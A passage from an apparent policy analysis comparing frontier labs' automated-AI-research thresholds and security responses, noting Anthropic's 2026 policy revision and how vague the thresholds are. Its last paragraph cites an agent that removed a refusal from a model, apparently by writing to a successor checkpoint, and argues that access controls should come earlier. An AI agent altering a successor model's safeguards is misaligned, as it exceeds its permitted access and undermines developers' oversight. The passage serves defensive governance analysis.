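| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025: lower threshold | Can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Anthropic's ASL-3 security, plus a written case on the risk of misaligned models |
| Anthropic: upper threshold | Could compress two years of average progress from 2018–2024 into one | At least ASL-4 security |

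Google DeepMind also applies its safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its research thresholds.

The companies revise these documents often. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version in the table with a policy built around safety roadmaps and risk reports. It also dropped its promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, so the link between a capability and a fixed response is weaker than the table shows.

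The definitions also leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI's September claim to have an "automated research intern" sounds fairly close to its High threshold, but an intern that often needs help isn't obviously equal to a mid-career engineer. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold requires an estimate of how fast AI would have progressed without the model, which nobody can observe.

A larger problem is that removing a refusal, as Irregular's agent did, takes far less research skill than any of these thresholds describe. A developer that waited for a research threshold before restricting checkpoint access would act too late to prevent this kind of change. It would do better to base the restrictions on what an agent's account can do, starting with the first agent that can write to a candidate successor.
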